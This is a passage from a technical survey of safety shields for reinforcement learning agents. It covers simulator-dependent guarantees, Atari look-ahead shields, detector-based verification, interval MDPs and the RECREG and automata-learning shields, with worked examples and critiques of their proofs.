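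Since 2025, researchers have also had language models draft the formal model from a plain-language description. This helps because few people who train agents can write PRISM or differential dynamic logic. Software can check much of the draft. A parser finds syntax errors, a model checker finds states with no way out, and a theorem prover rejects proofs with gaps. These tools have a good chance of catching mathematical mistakes.

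Automatic checks cannot catch a false assumption about the physical system, and automatic revision can even introduce one. Suppose an engineer asks a language model to revise the model of the 6-litre tank until a shield exists. The language model could enlarge the tank, or it could add a line stating that at least 1 litre flows out every second. With that line, three seconds with the valve open would add at most 3 litres, the game would have a solution, and every automatic check would pass. The engineer would have to inspect the pipes to find out whether the line is true.

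## Reading the abstract state from a simulator or from sensors

A shield can look up the permitted actions only if it has the current abstract state. On a real robot, this state comes from sensors, which make errors. In most experiments, it comes from the simulator, which stores the exact position of every object. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) observed in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* that all earlier methods for imposing formal safety constraints on a learning agent had relied on such noise-free states. The practice is still common. For example, the grid-world shields in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use the agent's exact square.

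### Three kinds of privileged access

Experiments use simulators in other ways that a deployment would not allow. A program can restart the simulator from any state, or run it ahead of the agent to determine where an action leads. Guarantees differ in which kinds of access they depend on.

| Access | What needs it | What remains after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Reading exact positions | Any shield whose abstraction map takes the true state as input | The proof about the abstraction. It covers the real system only if the sensors deliver the right abstract state, or if the proof allows for their errors. |
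| Restarting from any state | PAC guarantees that require many samples of every state and action | The estimated probabilities, provided that the real ones are the same as the simulator's. |
| Looking ahead | Shields that try out actions before the agent takes them | Nothing, unless a simulator runs alongside the real system, starts from its true current state and predicts it correctly. |

Suppose an engineer wants to know how often "right" at position 7 of the corridor ends in the pit. With restarts, a program can put the simulated robot at 7 a hundred times without damaging anything, whereas the same falls would wreck a real robot. A program can collect samples for the PAC shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues in this way, even from states that an ordinary run rarely reaches. The shield also has to read the robot's current position, because the samples don't show whether it is now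 at 6 or at 7. A look-ahead shield needs no samples, because it copies the simulator, tries "right" in the copy and checks whether the robot falls.

An absolute guarantee from an expert's model requires only the current state, because the model already specifies what each action can lead to.

### Looking ahead in Atari games

Most Atari games have no written model. Their rules are in the program code, which runs inside an emulator, software that imitates the old console. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the emulator itself as the transition model. This model is exact, and it needs no abstraction map because the emulator can save and restore its full state.

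The researchers still had to write the safety labels. A game's state consists of 128 bytes of memory and a few registers and timers, but they found it difficult to work out what the bytes mean, so they wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games using the life counter, the score and the colours of particular pixels. They say the labels based on pixels took the most work and are the most prone to mistakes.

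The researchers first tested agents without a shield. Both the agents and the Atari games, once started, were deterministic, so each starting state led to exactly one run. Following that run to the end shows whether the agent is safe from that start. They used 30 starting states per game and checked seven trained agents against all 43 properties. Only 72 of the 301 checks found an agent that was safe from every start, and every agent violated 24 of the properties. Some of these were easy to satisfy. In Assault, for example, a gun overheats if the player fires too often, and the player only has to pause to prevent this.

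The shield looks a fixed number of steps H ahead. Before each move, it restores copies of the current state and searches for a sequence of H actions that begins with the agent's highest-ranked action and passes through no unsafe state. If no such sequence exists, it tries the agent's second-ranked action, and so on. With 18 actions and H = 5, there are 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, sequences in the worst case. Usually the agent's own plan is safe and the search ends immediately. With H = 5 and no retraining, two of the agents satisfied all the properties whose violations come from the last few actions, such as the one about the gun.

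The guarantee covers only H steps. In Bowling, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the player throws it. By the time a five-step search detects the miss, every action leads to it, so the shield lets the agent act as it would have without the shield. One agent violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with or without the shield. The winning region of a safety game is not limited to H steps, but computing it requires a list of all the states, which the emulator does not provide.

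The search also depends on the game being deterministic, because one safe sequence is enough only if the game does exactly what the copy did. Some versions of the Atari benchmark randomly repeat the previous action, often with a probability of 25%, and in those versions the shield would have to check every possible outcome of every action.

An Atari agent loses nothing at deployment by relying on the emulator, because the emulator is its environment. A warehouse robot would need a simulator that starts from the robot's true current state, which would have to be read from sensors, and simulator errors could add up with every step of the search. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, use look-ahead for a less demanding purpose. In their grid worlds, the shield simulates only safe behaviour and uses the results to choose the safe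 action with the highest predicted reward. Even short look-aheads could find the best path. As long as the set of safe actions is right, a wrong reward prediction makes the agent slower but not unsafe.

### Replacing the simulator's state with an object detector

The first attempts to do without the simulator's state used computer vision to find the objects that matter for safety. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) located objects in the Atari game Road Runner by comparing stored pictures of them with the screen. A shield then kept the bird away from a car and a coyote but ignored the bird seed, which earns points but does not affect safety.

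Hunt and colleagues developed this idea into a system called VSRL (for "verifiably safe reinforcement learning"). It has three components:

- A neural network, the object detector, takes an image and returns the positions of the objects that matter for safety.
- A shield checks each proposed action against these positions. It uses rules like the braking rule, which a theorem prover has verified. If the action is unsafe, the shield picks one of the safe actions at random.
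- The agent learns from the whole image, so it can pursue rewards that the detector knows nothing about.

Hunt and colleagues trained the detector using only one picture of each object and one of the background. A program generated as many labelled images as necessary by flipping and rotating the objects and pasting them onto the background at random positions. The labels came from these positions, so nobody had to read them from the simulator. The detector was ready before the agent took its first action.

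The safety theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. The detector places every relevant object within a distance ε of its true position, and an upper limit on the number of objects is known.
2. The agent starts in a safe state, and as long as it takes only safe actions, it always has another safe action.
3. The model of the motion is correct, in the sense that it allows every change that can really happen.
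4. The model of the agent's behaviour allows everything that the agent does under the shield.

If these conditions hold throughout a run, every state in the run is safe, both during and after training. A second theorem states that if a learning algorithm would find the best policy without the shield, it will find the best safe policy with the shield.

Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with unshielded proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, in four simulated environments. The figures are medians over at least four training runs.

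| Environment | Task | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | Collect the X's and avoid the O's | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control | Follow a car without hitting it or falling behind | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Goal finding | Reach a goal without touching obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Pointmesses | Clean up messes, avoid obstacles, reach a goal | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

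In the last environment, VSRL never hit an obstacle, even though collisions can increase the agent's reward. When the agent hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and new messes take its place, and the agent earns rewards for cleaning them up.

The zeros show that the detector was good enough for these four environments, where the objects are simple shapes of constant size and look the same in use as in the pasted training images. On a road, a car can be wet, half hidden or a model missing from the training images. Hunt and colleagues call their four assumptions mild. The last three are no stronger than those behind other expert-written shields, but the first, about ε, is new, and they report no measured value of ε for their detector.

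### Testing the error bound

Take the car from the braking example again, with speed v = 10 metres per second, braking rate B = 5 and reaction time T = 0.1 seconds. Let D be the distance to the obstacle according to the detector. If the detector can misplace the car and the obstacle by up to ε/2 each, D can be wrong by up to ε. Hunt and colleagues give the rule that allows for this:

2B(D − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

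With D = 12 metres and ε = 0, the left side is 120 and the rule permits a whole-number acceleration of at most 4. With ε = 0.5, the left side falls to 115. The right side is 100 + 7 × 2.02 = 114.14 for a = 2 and 100 + 8 × 2.03 = 116.24 for a = 3, so the limit drops to 2. With ε = 1, the car has to brake. A realistic error bound therefore reduces performance, which gives an engineer who wants a car that accelerates quickly a reason to choose a smaller one.

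If the true error is larger than ε, the proof no longer applies. Suppose the engineer assumes ε = 0.5, but the detector reports 12 metres when the true distance is 11. The rule permits a = 2. After 0.1 seconds the car has covered 1.01 metres and is driving at 10.2 metres per second. It now needs 10.4 metres to stop but has only 9.99, so it will hit the obstacle even if it brakes fully from then on.

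Tests can support a claim about most images but not about every image. If an engineer tests a detector on 5,000 random images and finds no error above ε, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 0.06%, at 95% confidence. At ten images a second, that is about one error every three minutes. Many of these errors would be harmless, since the car is usually far from any obstacle. But missing an obstacle altogether also violates the assumption, and no reasonable ε can allow for it.

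The theorem has another weak point, which is easier to fix. It shows that the *detected* positions are safe, but it also requires the motion model to fit those positions. Suppose the detector places a parked car 0.2 metres too far away in one image and 0.2 metres too close in the next, a tenth of a second later. Both errors are within ε = 0.5, but the car's detected position has moved 0.4 metres. If the model assumes that parked cars stand still, then strictly speaking the theorem no longer applies.

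For the braking rule, an argument about the true distance avoids this problem. The true distance is at least D − ε, so any acceleration that the rule permits would also be permissible with perfect sensors. If the rule permits nothing, the car brakes fully, and this is safe because the car could still stop in time at the previous step. The car therefore never hits the obstacle, however the detected position jumps about within its bound. (The argument takes the speed v as known. A single image does not show it.)

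### Putting the camera into the proof

VSRL separates perception from control, and its shield needs only the positions of objects. Many newer controllers are single neural networks that map a camera image directly to an action. In 2025, several groups worked on proving, before deployment, that such a controller is safe in a closed loop. In this loop, the state determines the image, the network maps the image to an action, and the action and the dynamics determine the next state.

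A proof has to follow a whole set of states through the loop of camera, network and dynamics. If a car is between 11 and 12 metres from an obstacle, the verifier has to compute a range for every pixel of the image, then for the braking force, and then for the next distance. Existing tools can compute the range of the network's outputs, and the methods discussed here all assume the dynamics are known. The camera is the difficult part because no equation gives the image for a state. Researchers have tried learning to predict the image from the state, deriving it from geometry, and avoiding images altogether.

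#### Learned state-to-image models

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to generate the camera image from the state. The network also takes ten random inputs, which represent things the state leaves out, such as lighting and road texture. The proof assumes that for any state and any surroundings, some values of the random inputs produce an image within ε of the real one. The verifier considers all values of these inputs and every image within ε of the generated ones, so under this assumption, the set of states it computes contains every state the real system can reach.

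Checking every possible starting state this way would take too long, so Ma and colleagues sample 2,000 of them and try to verify each one for a fixed number of steps. A standard statistical bound extends the result to the rest. If the verifier succeeds for 1,900 of the 2,000 (95%), then with 95% confidence at least 92% of all starting states are safe. The guarantee is probabilistic only over starting states and covers the worst case for the surroundings.

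The tasks were to keep a taxiing aircraft on its line in a flight simulator, a simulated car in its lane, and a physical one-tenth-scale car in its lane in a miniature city. The researchers trained the image generators on 20,000 images with known states from each simulator. For the physical car, they adapted the simulated car's generator using photographs of 400 scenes, which they labelled by hand. They also trained the controllers to be easy to verify, which gave higher guaranteed probabilities than three earlier methods. However, the images were greyscale and 8 by 16 pixels.

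The bound on image error has the same weakness as the ε in VSRL. It has to hold for every state and all surroundings, and Ma and colleagues argue that it will, given enough data and a flexible enough generator. A wall poster that appears in none of the 400 photographs could make the bound false.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, object that the random inputs have no physical meaning, so a verifier has to allow a wide range for them, and the resulting set of images is far larger than what the camera can produce. Their own generator uses only the physical state. They call it a world model, but it predicts only the image, and the motion comes from known equations. Training gives more weight to the pixels that most affect the controller's action, which a program finds by covering small patches of an image one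 after another and recording how much the action changes. They also penalize the generator when the controller reacts differently to the generated image than to the real one.

The tests used a simulated braking car and three standard control tasks, with images of 96 by 96 pixels and runs of 20 steps. The verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on the margin by which a run meets its requirement, and these bounds were 1.9 to 69 times closer together than with a generator that has random inputs. The verifier divides all starting states into cells and tries to classify each one as safe or unsafe within 400 or 800 seconds. It left about 1% of the starting states unclassified for a car in a valley, 4% for a pendulum, 8% for a pole balanced on a cart, and 56% for the braking car.

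Geng and colleagues acknowledge that these results apply only to the loop with the generated images, and they leave the transfer to the real system for future work. On the three standard tasks, runs with generated images stayed within 1% of runs with real images, measured against the range of each state variable. For the braking car the average difference was 4.45%, so a proof that it stops just short of the obstacle is weak evidence that it would do so with the real camera. The generator also produces only one image per state, so it cannot represent the same road in both sun and rain.

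#### Geometric bounds on pixels

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, avoid learned image generators because these may leave out images that the camera can produce. They split the scene into its moving parts, such as a cart that slides and a pole on it that slides and rotates. If the pole's angle is between 40 and 45 degrees, for example, a program calculates a lower and an upper bound for each pixel that hold for every angle in that range. It then layers the parts to get bounds for the whole image and passes these through the controller and the dynamics.

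The resulting set of states provably contains every state the simulated system can reach. The method worked for the pole on a cart, a pendulum and a two-link arm, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Bounding one set of images at the largest size took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the pole and 26 for the arm. The bounds became looser with every time step and tended to be looser for larger images.

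The expert must now know how the scene is drawn, as well as the state and the dynamics. This is realistic for a simulator that draws two rods on a white background, but a real camera also records shadows and reflections, which are not separate parts that slide and rotate. Estornell and colleagues say that the method suits training in simulation and that real systems would need further guarantees.

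#### Perception abstractions estimated from sample runs

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) treat the camera and the vision network as one component that takes the true state and returns an estimate of it, so they don't need to model images. They measure how often this component makes each kind of error. In this report's terms, they learn the errors of the abstraction map from data, while the expert supplies the controller and the dynamics.

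Their main example is a car that has to gain momentum in a valley to get up a hill. A vision network estimates the car's position from noisy images, and the controller receives the true velocity. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers divide the positions and velocities into 1,008 tiles, place the car in each tile and record 100 position estimates. From these they compute a confidence interval for the probability of each error in each tile.
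2. They combine the intervals with the controller and the dynamics into a model with about 23,000 transitions. A model checker computes the lowest probability of success that is consistent with the intervals.
3. They collect new runs in the setting where the system will be used, and calculate how likely it is that the error probabilities there lie within the intervals.

The model checker found that a car at position 0.2 with velocity 0.07 reaches the goal within 200 steps with a probability of at least 99.91%. This case is easy because the car is already at top speed and needs only about four steps to reach the goal at 0.45. A second task, in which an agent must reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier, better tests how tight the bounds are. The guaranteed probability of success from the usual start was 69%, but the agent succeeded in every real run used for comparison.

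The validation step addresses the gap between simulation and deployment. In the waypoint task, shifting the position estimates by 2.45 units or more reduced the success rate to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The calculated confidence that the old model still applied was zero in all ten shifted settings and between 65% and 78% in four unshifted ones. The tests excluded smaller shifts, where an engineer would most need help, because it was not possible to establish whether the model still held there.

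The confidence figures are also weaker guarantees than they appear. Each tile has its own confidence, and Peper and colleagues report the median because some tiles have too little data for a meaningful value. With a median of 75%, the tiles next to the barrier, where errors do the most harm, could still have a confidence of zero. The theorem for new environments covers only the lowest confidence over all tiles.

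The model also assumes that the error at each step is independent of earlier errors. Under this assumption, a vision system that misses an obstacle in one image out of ten will miss it three times in a row with a probability of 0.1%. But if a low sun causes the misses, they will cluster, and the probability of three in a row may be close to 10%. The confidence intervals don't account for this clustering because they describe only how frequent the errors are.

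This method still requires privileged access, although the finished system no longer uses it for the position. Placing the car in each of 1,008 tiles requires a simulator that can start the car anywhere, and measuring an error requires the true position. The validation data also need true positions, so engineers have to equip the deployment site with a second, more accurate measuring system while they collect the data.

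## Learning transition probabilities between known abstract states

Experts often know what can happen in an environment but not how likely it is. For example, an engineer may be able to list every tile of a slippery floor and mark the ones with lava, but still have to guess the probability of a slip. A wrong guess can invalidate the safety proof. One remedy is to keep the expert's abstract states and safety labels and estimate only the transition probabilities from data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this and account for the uncertainty of the estimates in the shield.

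### From counts to intervals

The method needs a simulator that can start from any abstract state. A program tries every action in every state N times and counts how often each next state occurs. Suppose the action "right" on some tile causes a slip in 100 of 1,000 tries. The point estimate is 10%, but the real probability could easily be 9% or 11%.

The program therefore computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. Its upper end is the slip probability at which seeing 100 or fewer slips has probability τ/2, and its lower end is the slip probability at which seeing 100 or more has probability τ/2. The interval misses the true slip probability with probability at most τ.

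The safety proof holds only if all the intervals are right at once. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 possible transitions, so an overall confidence of 95% leaves each interval an error probability of τ = 0.05/40,000. At that level, the interval for the slip runs from about 6% to 15%, roughly twice the width of a single interval at 95% confidence, which would run from 8% to 12%. With more samples, such as 2,000 slips in 20,000 tries, the interval narrows to between 9% and 11%.

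### Transitions that never occur in the sample

The harder cases are transitions that the program never sees. For these, the upper end of the interval is

1 − (τ/2)^(1/N).

The table gives its value in the 100-state example. The last column assumes that every action in every state might have an unseen transition, and that this transition leads into lava.

| Tries per state and action | Tries in total | Highest probability of an unseen transition | Worst-case chance of lava within 100 steps |
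|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | 76% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 400,000 | 1.4% | 76% |
| 20,000 | 8 million | 0.07% | 6.9% |

The bound shrinks as N grows but never reaches zero. Over unlimited time, even a tiny chance of falling at each step makes a fall certain in the worst case, so no number of samples is enough to support a guarantee that has no time limit. The expert therefore has to add some knowledge, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider two kinds.

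The expert may know the graph of the environment, meaning which transitions are possible. A robot in a corridor cannot jump from position 2 to position 8, so that transition gets probability 0 without any samples.

Alternatively, the expert may know a minimum probability p_min for every possible transition. The program then adds up the lower ends of the intervals for the next states it has seen. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another next state. In the example, if an action has always led to the same state, ruling out any other takes 279 tries when p_min is 5%, 1,422 when it is 1%, and about 14,300 when it is 0.1%. But p_min is an assumption that the samples cannot confirm. A hazard that occurs once in a million steps would violate it and would probably never show up in the counts.

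### Planning against the worst case

The intervals turn the MDP into a *robust MDP*, which has a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible transition probabilities for each state and action instead of one known distribution. The lowest achievable accident probability β(s) now comes from a game. The agent picks an action, and an adversary picks the probabilities from the set:

- β(s) = 1 if s is unsafe;
- otherwise β(s) = the minimum over actions a of the maximum over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · β(s′).

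With intervals, the maximum is easy to compute. The adversary assigns the most dangerous next states as much probability as the intervals allow. If a slip on the tile above ends in lava, the shield uses a risk of 15% instead of 10%.

The rule for the violation budget becomes stricter in the same way. The expected budget must not grow, whichever probabilities the adversary picks. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms, with an estimated probability of 50% each, and the agent allocates its whole budget of 5% to the first room. If the 50% were exact, the agent could take a 10% risk there. If the interval runs from 40% to 60%, the adversary picks 60%, and the agent can take only an 8.3% risk (5%/0.6).

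The soundness theorem assumes that the true probabilities lie inside the intervals and that β in the starting state is at most the permitted accident probability p. Under these assumptions, every policy that the shield admits has an accident in the real environment with probability at most p. The intervals contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, so this bound also holds with 95% confidence. It applies during both training and later use, with any learning algorithm. It still requires that merged states behave alike and that the simulator has the same probabilities as the real environment.

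A second theorem states that the best policy under the shield earns nearly as much reward as the best safe policy. It additionally requires that the history of abstract states and actions determines the history of real states. Otherwise, the best safe policy might take risks in one real state and avoid them in another, and a shield that uses only the abstract history could not guarantee that this is safe. The condition holds if the abstraction merges no states. It also holds in a Pacman game whose abstraction leaves out the coins, because Pacman's path determines which coins are gone. It fails in one of the paper's test tasks, where the abstraction leaves out a data buffer that empties at random. The shield for that task is still sound, but the theorem does not apply to it.

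Even where it applies, the theorem describes what happens as data accumulate and is not a practical estimate. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the safest policy's worst-case risk is one percentage point below the limit. The learned probabilities would have to be accurate to about two in a million to ensure that the shield reduces the return by at most a tenth of its possible range. For an event with a probability near 50%, this accuracy requires on the order of a trillion samples per state and action.

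The method also wastes samples when many transitions share one physical cause. It computes a separate interval for each state and action, so the adversary can choose a high slip probability on one tile and a low one on the next. If the expert knows that every tile is equally slippery, the program can pool the samples. In the example, pooling 1,000 tries from each of 400 pairs would give 400,000 tries for estimating a single slip probability, with a 95% interval from 9.9% to 10.1%. Robust MDPs can in principle express such links between states, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that computing the best policy is then NP-hard in general, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

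### Known, estimated and interval models compared

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in three environments, with two variants of each:

- **Media streaming.** The agent refills a data buffer and loses reward when it runs empty. In one variant, it may use the fast refill at most 50 times in 100 steps. In the other, each refill randomly raises or lowers a danger level, which must stay at or below 20.
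- **A slippery grid with bombs.** In one variant, the agent has to avoid the bombs. In the other, it may step on one if it reaches a medic within 10 steps and stays for another step.
- **Pacman.** The agent collects coins and avoids a ghost. In the second variant, Pacman slips in 10% of his moves.

The Pacman abstraction has only 4,624 states because it leaves out the coins, which do not affect safety. The map has 28 free cells, so there can be 2²⁸, or about 268 million, arrangements of coins for each position of Pacman and the ghost.

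The researchers compared four shields. The first used the true probabilities and the second used point estimates. The other two used intervals with 95% overall confidence, one with a known graph and the other with a known minimum probability. The program drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. The grid has 225 cells and 5 actions, so 20,000 samples per pair requires 22.5 million simulated steps. The 22-state automaton for the medic rule requires no extra samples, because its transitions are known.

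With small and moderate samples, the shield built from point estimates often failed to meet the safety requirement, although its agents earned high rewards, for example in Pacman. This can happen because a small sample may contain no accidents. If an action has a 5% risk of an accident and the program tries it 10 times, there is a 60% chance that it sees none and estimates the risk as 0. A shield that looks for the action with the lowest estimated risk will tend to pick actions whose samples happened to contain few accidents.

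The interval shields met the requirement wherever the researchers could build them. In slippery Pacman, they could not build one from small samples, even though the requirement allows the ghost to catch Pacman in up to half of all episodes. The intervals were so wide that no policy was safe enough in the worst case. With somewhat more data, they could build a shield, but it was conservative and rewards were low. As the samples grew, rewards approached those under the shield with the true probabilities.

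Two details limit what these results can confirm. Each evaluation consisted of only 15 episodes, so a single violation lowers the measured safety to 93%. For the medic rule, which requires 99%, the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements. The software also raises the budget of every next state by the same amount above β instead of letting the agent distribute the budget freely. This is safe, but it prevents the agent from saving its whole budget for one of two rooms, which the near-optimality theorem assumes it can do.

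### RECREG

RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's system, can estimate risks from the agent's own experience while the agent learns its task. It does not need a simulator that can start from any state.

RECREG trains a task policy to maximize reward and a backup policy only to minimize the probability of an accident. Before each step, RECREG estimates the probability of an accident if the agent takes the proposed action and the backup policy takes over afterwards. If this probability is below the step's threshold ε_t, the agent may take the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. The thresholds must add up to at most the permitted total ε, so with ε = 1% and 100 steps, each step could get 0.01%.

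A blocked action receives a value of 0 in the task policy's table, so the agent learns to stop proposing it. This works only if rewards are never negative. In a task with only penalties, a value of 0 would make the blocked actions look best.

The three modes differ in how they obtain the accident probability:

| Mode | What it knows at the start | How it obtains the risk | When the guarantee starts |
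|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | All transition probabilities | Model checking before training | At the first step |
| Model-based | States and labels | Estimates the probabilities and runs a model checker during training | After enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | States and labels | Learns the risk of each action directly, by trial and error | Only in the limit of unlimited experience |

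The learned modes look only H steps ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that H is large enough to reveal every action whose risk exceeds the threshold. This is reasonable for a car that can no longer brake in time, because the crash follows soon. It is wrong for a 50-step path that the agent cannot leave and that has a 0.1% risk at each step. The total risk is 4.9%, but looking four steps ahead detects only 0.4%.

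Their first theorem, which underlies all three modes, states that the total risk stays within ε if the backup policy alone would keep it within ε from the start. The proof misses a case. Let ε be 1% over 100 steps, and suppose every action in the first state has a 0.9% risk. RECREG rejects the agent's action, but the backup policy takes the same 0.9% risk. An agent that survives can then take a risk of just under 0.01% at each of the remaining 99 steps, for a total of about 1.9%. The bound holds if the engineer also counts the backup policy's initial risk towards ε.

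#### How many visits the guarantee needs

For the model-based mode, a second theorem gives a number of visits to every state and action that is enough for the guarantee. It is of the order of

(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|S||A|/δ),

where ε′ is the permitted error in the estimated risk, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the chance that the data mislead. Errors in the transition probabilities add up over the H steps, so with H = 20 and ε′ = 0.01, each distribution has to be accurate to 0.01/20, or 0.05 percentage points. The number of samples grows with the square of the accuracy, which gives the factor of 4 million. The factor |S| appears because each distribution may spread over all the states.

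For 1,000 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 4.5 × 10¹⁰ visits to each of the 4,000 state-action pairs. With the constants from the proof, it gives about 6 × 10⁹. Even the smaller number of visits would take more than 270 years at 2,600 steps a second, the fastest speed that Goodall and Belardinelli report. If the expert knows that each action has only five possible results, the same calculation gives about 120 million visits per pair. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so a real system may need much less data, but no experiment of ordinary length gets its guarantee from this theorem.

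The theorem also requires visits to the dangerous pairs, such as "right" at the edge of the pit, which a working shield prevents. Unless someone provides a simulator or old records, the agent therefore has to collect the data before the guarantee applies, and may have accidents while doing so.

#### Results in small environments

In exact mode, Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with ProbShield, an earlier budget shield for known probabilities. RECREG earned more reward in all four tasks, for example 26.3 against 19.0 on a slippery grid with bombs. In these experiments, RECREG started with the whole permitted risk, subtracted the immediate risk of each step and carried the rest forward, rather than giving each step a fixed share. The result is still surprising. The budget shield permits the best safe policies, but RECREG may exclude some of them because it does not divide the remaining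 risk among the possible next states. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the result to the budget shield's action space. An agent that has to assign budgets as well as choose moves has more to learn, so it may not find the good policies that the shield permits. Each method's measured safety was slightly below the required level in one task, by no more than about one standard error.

The disadvantage of not knowing the transition probabilities is clearest in Mini Pacman, which has 8,124 states. The agent receives a reward of 1 for collecting a piece of food and must avoid a ghost in 99% of episodes. Results are averaged over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs.

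| Method | Episodes without a violation | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without a shield | 39.6% | 0.989 |
| RECREG, exact | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| RECREG, model-based | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| RECREG, model-free | 89.4% | 0.912 |

The agent with exact probabilities got the food almost every time and met the requirement. The model-based agent got the food in about 6% of episodes and still fell just short of the required 99%. The model-free agent usually got the food, but the ghost caught it about ten times as often as the requirement allows.

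The learned modes did better in the smaller environments. On a 20-by-20 grid with lava, both kept the agent safe in 99.8% of episodes, above the required 95%, and the agent nearly always reached the goal. The results for the larger grid with bombs are harder to judge because the paper gives the requirement as 99% in its tables but 97.5% in its description of the environment. The learned modes kept the agent safe in 96.7% to 99.6% of episodes there, so most of these results meet the lower requirement but not the higher one.

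#### The Atari version

When an environment has too many states for a table, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that learns a world model from images. The shield estimates the risk of an action from 512 continuations simulated in that model.

They tested this version on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine with limited oxygen rescues divers. Under the first rule, the submarine may surface only with a diver on board, must not run out of oxygen and must not be hit. Under the second, it must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The comparison included DreamerV3 without a safety rule, a version that learns from penalties, and approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), an earlier shield by the same researchers.

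| Method | Score, rule 1 | Violation rate, rule 1 (× 10⁻⁴) | Score, rule 2 | Violation rate, rule 2 (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no safety rule | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with penalties | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
| AMBS | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |

RECREG had the highest scores but not the lowest violation rates. The shield helped much more with the second rule, because the first largely describes good play, so an agent without a shield already has a reason to follow it. With only five runs per method, the differences between RECREG and AMBS under the second rule are within the margin of error.

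These figures carry no formal guarantee, even if the world model is perfect. The threshold was 1% at every step, and an episode can last 27,000 steps, so the thresholds can add up to 270. The theorem gives a meaningful bound only when that sum is below 1.

### Inferring abstract states from traces

All these methods need a list of abstract states. For discrete environments, *automata learning* can infer one from traces, which are records of the agent's actions and observations. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) uses it to build shields during training. An expert still writes the function that reduces each real state to an observation relevant to safety. In the paper's grid worlds, the observation consists of the type of ground and the directions of any pits next to the agent.

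The learning algorithm, IOAlergia, works in three steps:

1. It arranges the traces in a tree. Traces that begin the same way share a branch, and each branch carries a count of its traces.
2. It compares pairs of nodes. If a statistical test finds no significant difference between what follows them, the algorithm merges them into one state.
3. It divides the counts by their totals to get transition probabilities.

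In the corridor example, a shield that knows only the robot's current sensor reading has to forbid "right" at both 6 and 7. In the traces, after the robot arrives from 5, one "right" leads to the same reading again and a second leads to the pit. The two nodes have the same reading but different futures, so with enough traces the algorithm keeps them separate. The shield can then allow the first "right" and block the second.

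If the wheels sometimes spin in place, the robot's position can no longer be determined from its history. With a 10% chance of spinning, a robot that has pressed "right" once at 6 is at 7 with a probability of 90%. After a second press, it has fallen into the pit with a probability of 81%, and if it hasn't fallen, the probability that it is at 7 changes again. Each such probability distribution over positions may need its own state. Tappler and colleagues observed this kind of growth in the number of states. In their smallest worlds with walls, the learned model had slightly more states than the world had tiles.

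After every 1,000 training episodes, the algorithm built a new model from all the traces so far, and a model checker computed a new shield from it. The shield looked two steps ahead and blocked an action if its probability of staying safe was less than 95% of the safest available action's. The tests covered 24 slippery grid worlds in three layouts, with 30 runs in each.

The shield helped most where the route to the goal ran close to the pits. In medium-sized worlds with this layout, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents still failed to reach it consistently after 30,000 episodes. In a second layout, where good routes avoided the pits, the shield made hardly any difference. In the third, which had walls, it helped once the learned model was smaller than the world.

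These shields reduce accidents but come with no guarantee for a finite number of traces. One reason is how they handle actions the agent has never tried in a given state. During training, the model treats such an action as having no effect, because otherwise the shield would block all exploration. The agent therefore has to fall into a pit before the shield can prevent such falls. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues recommend treating every untried action as unsafe.

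The merging step creates another risk, which that assumption does not remove. The algorithm merges two nodes unless the traces show evidence of a difference, and small sets of traces often contain too little evidence. Suppose "right" is harmless after one history and has a 5% risk of a fall after another, and each case was tried 20 times. There is a 36% chance that the traces contain no fall, and so no evidence for keeping the nodes apart. Clopper–Pearson intervals for the merged state would not reveal the mistake, because they measure the uncertainty of its average risk and are computed as if the merge were correct.

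## Learning continuous dynamics for verification

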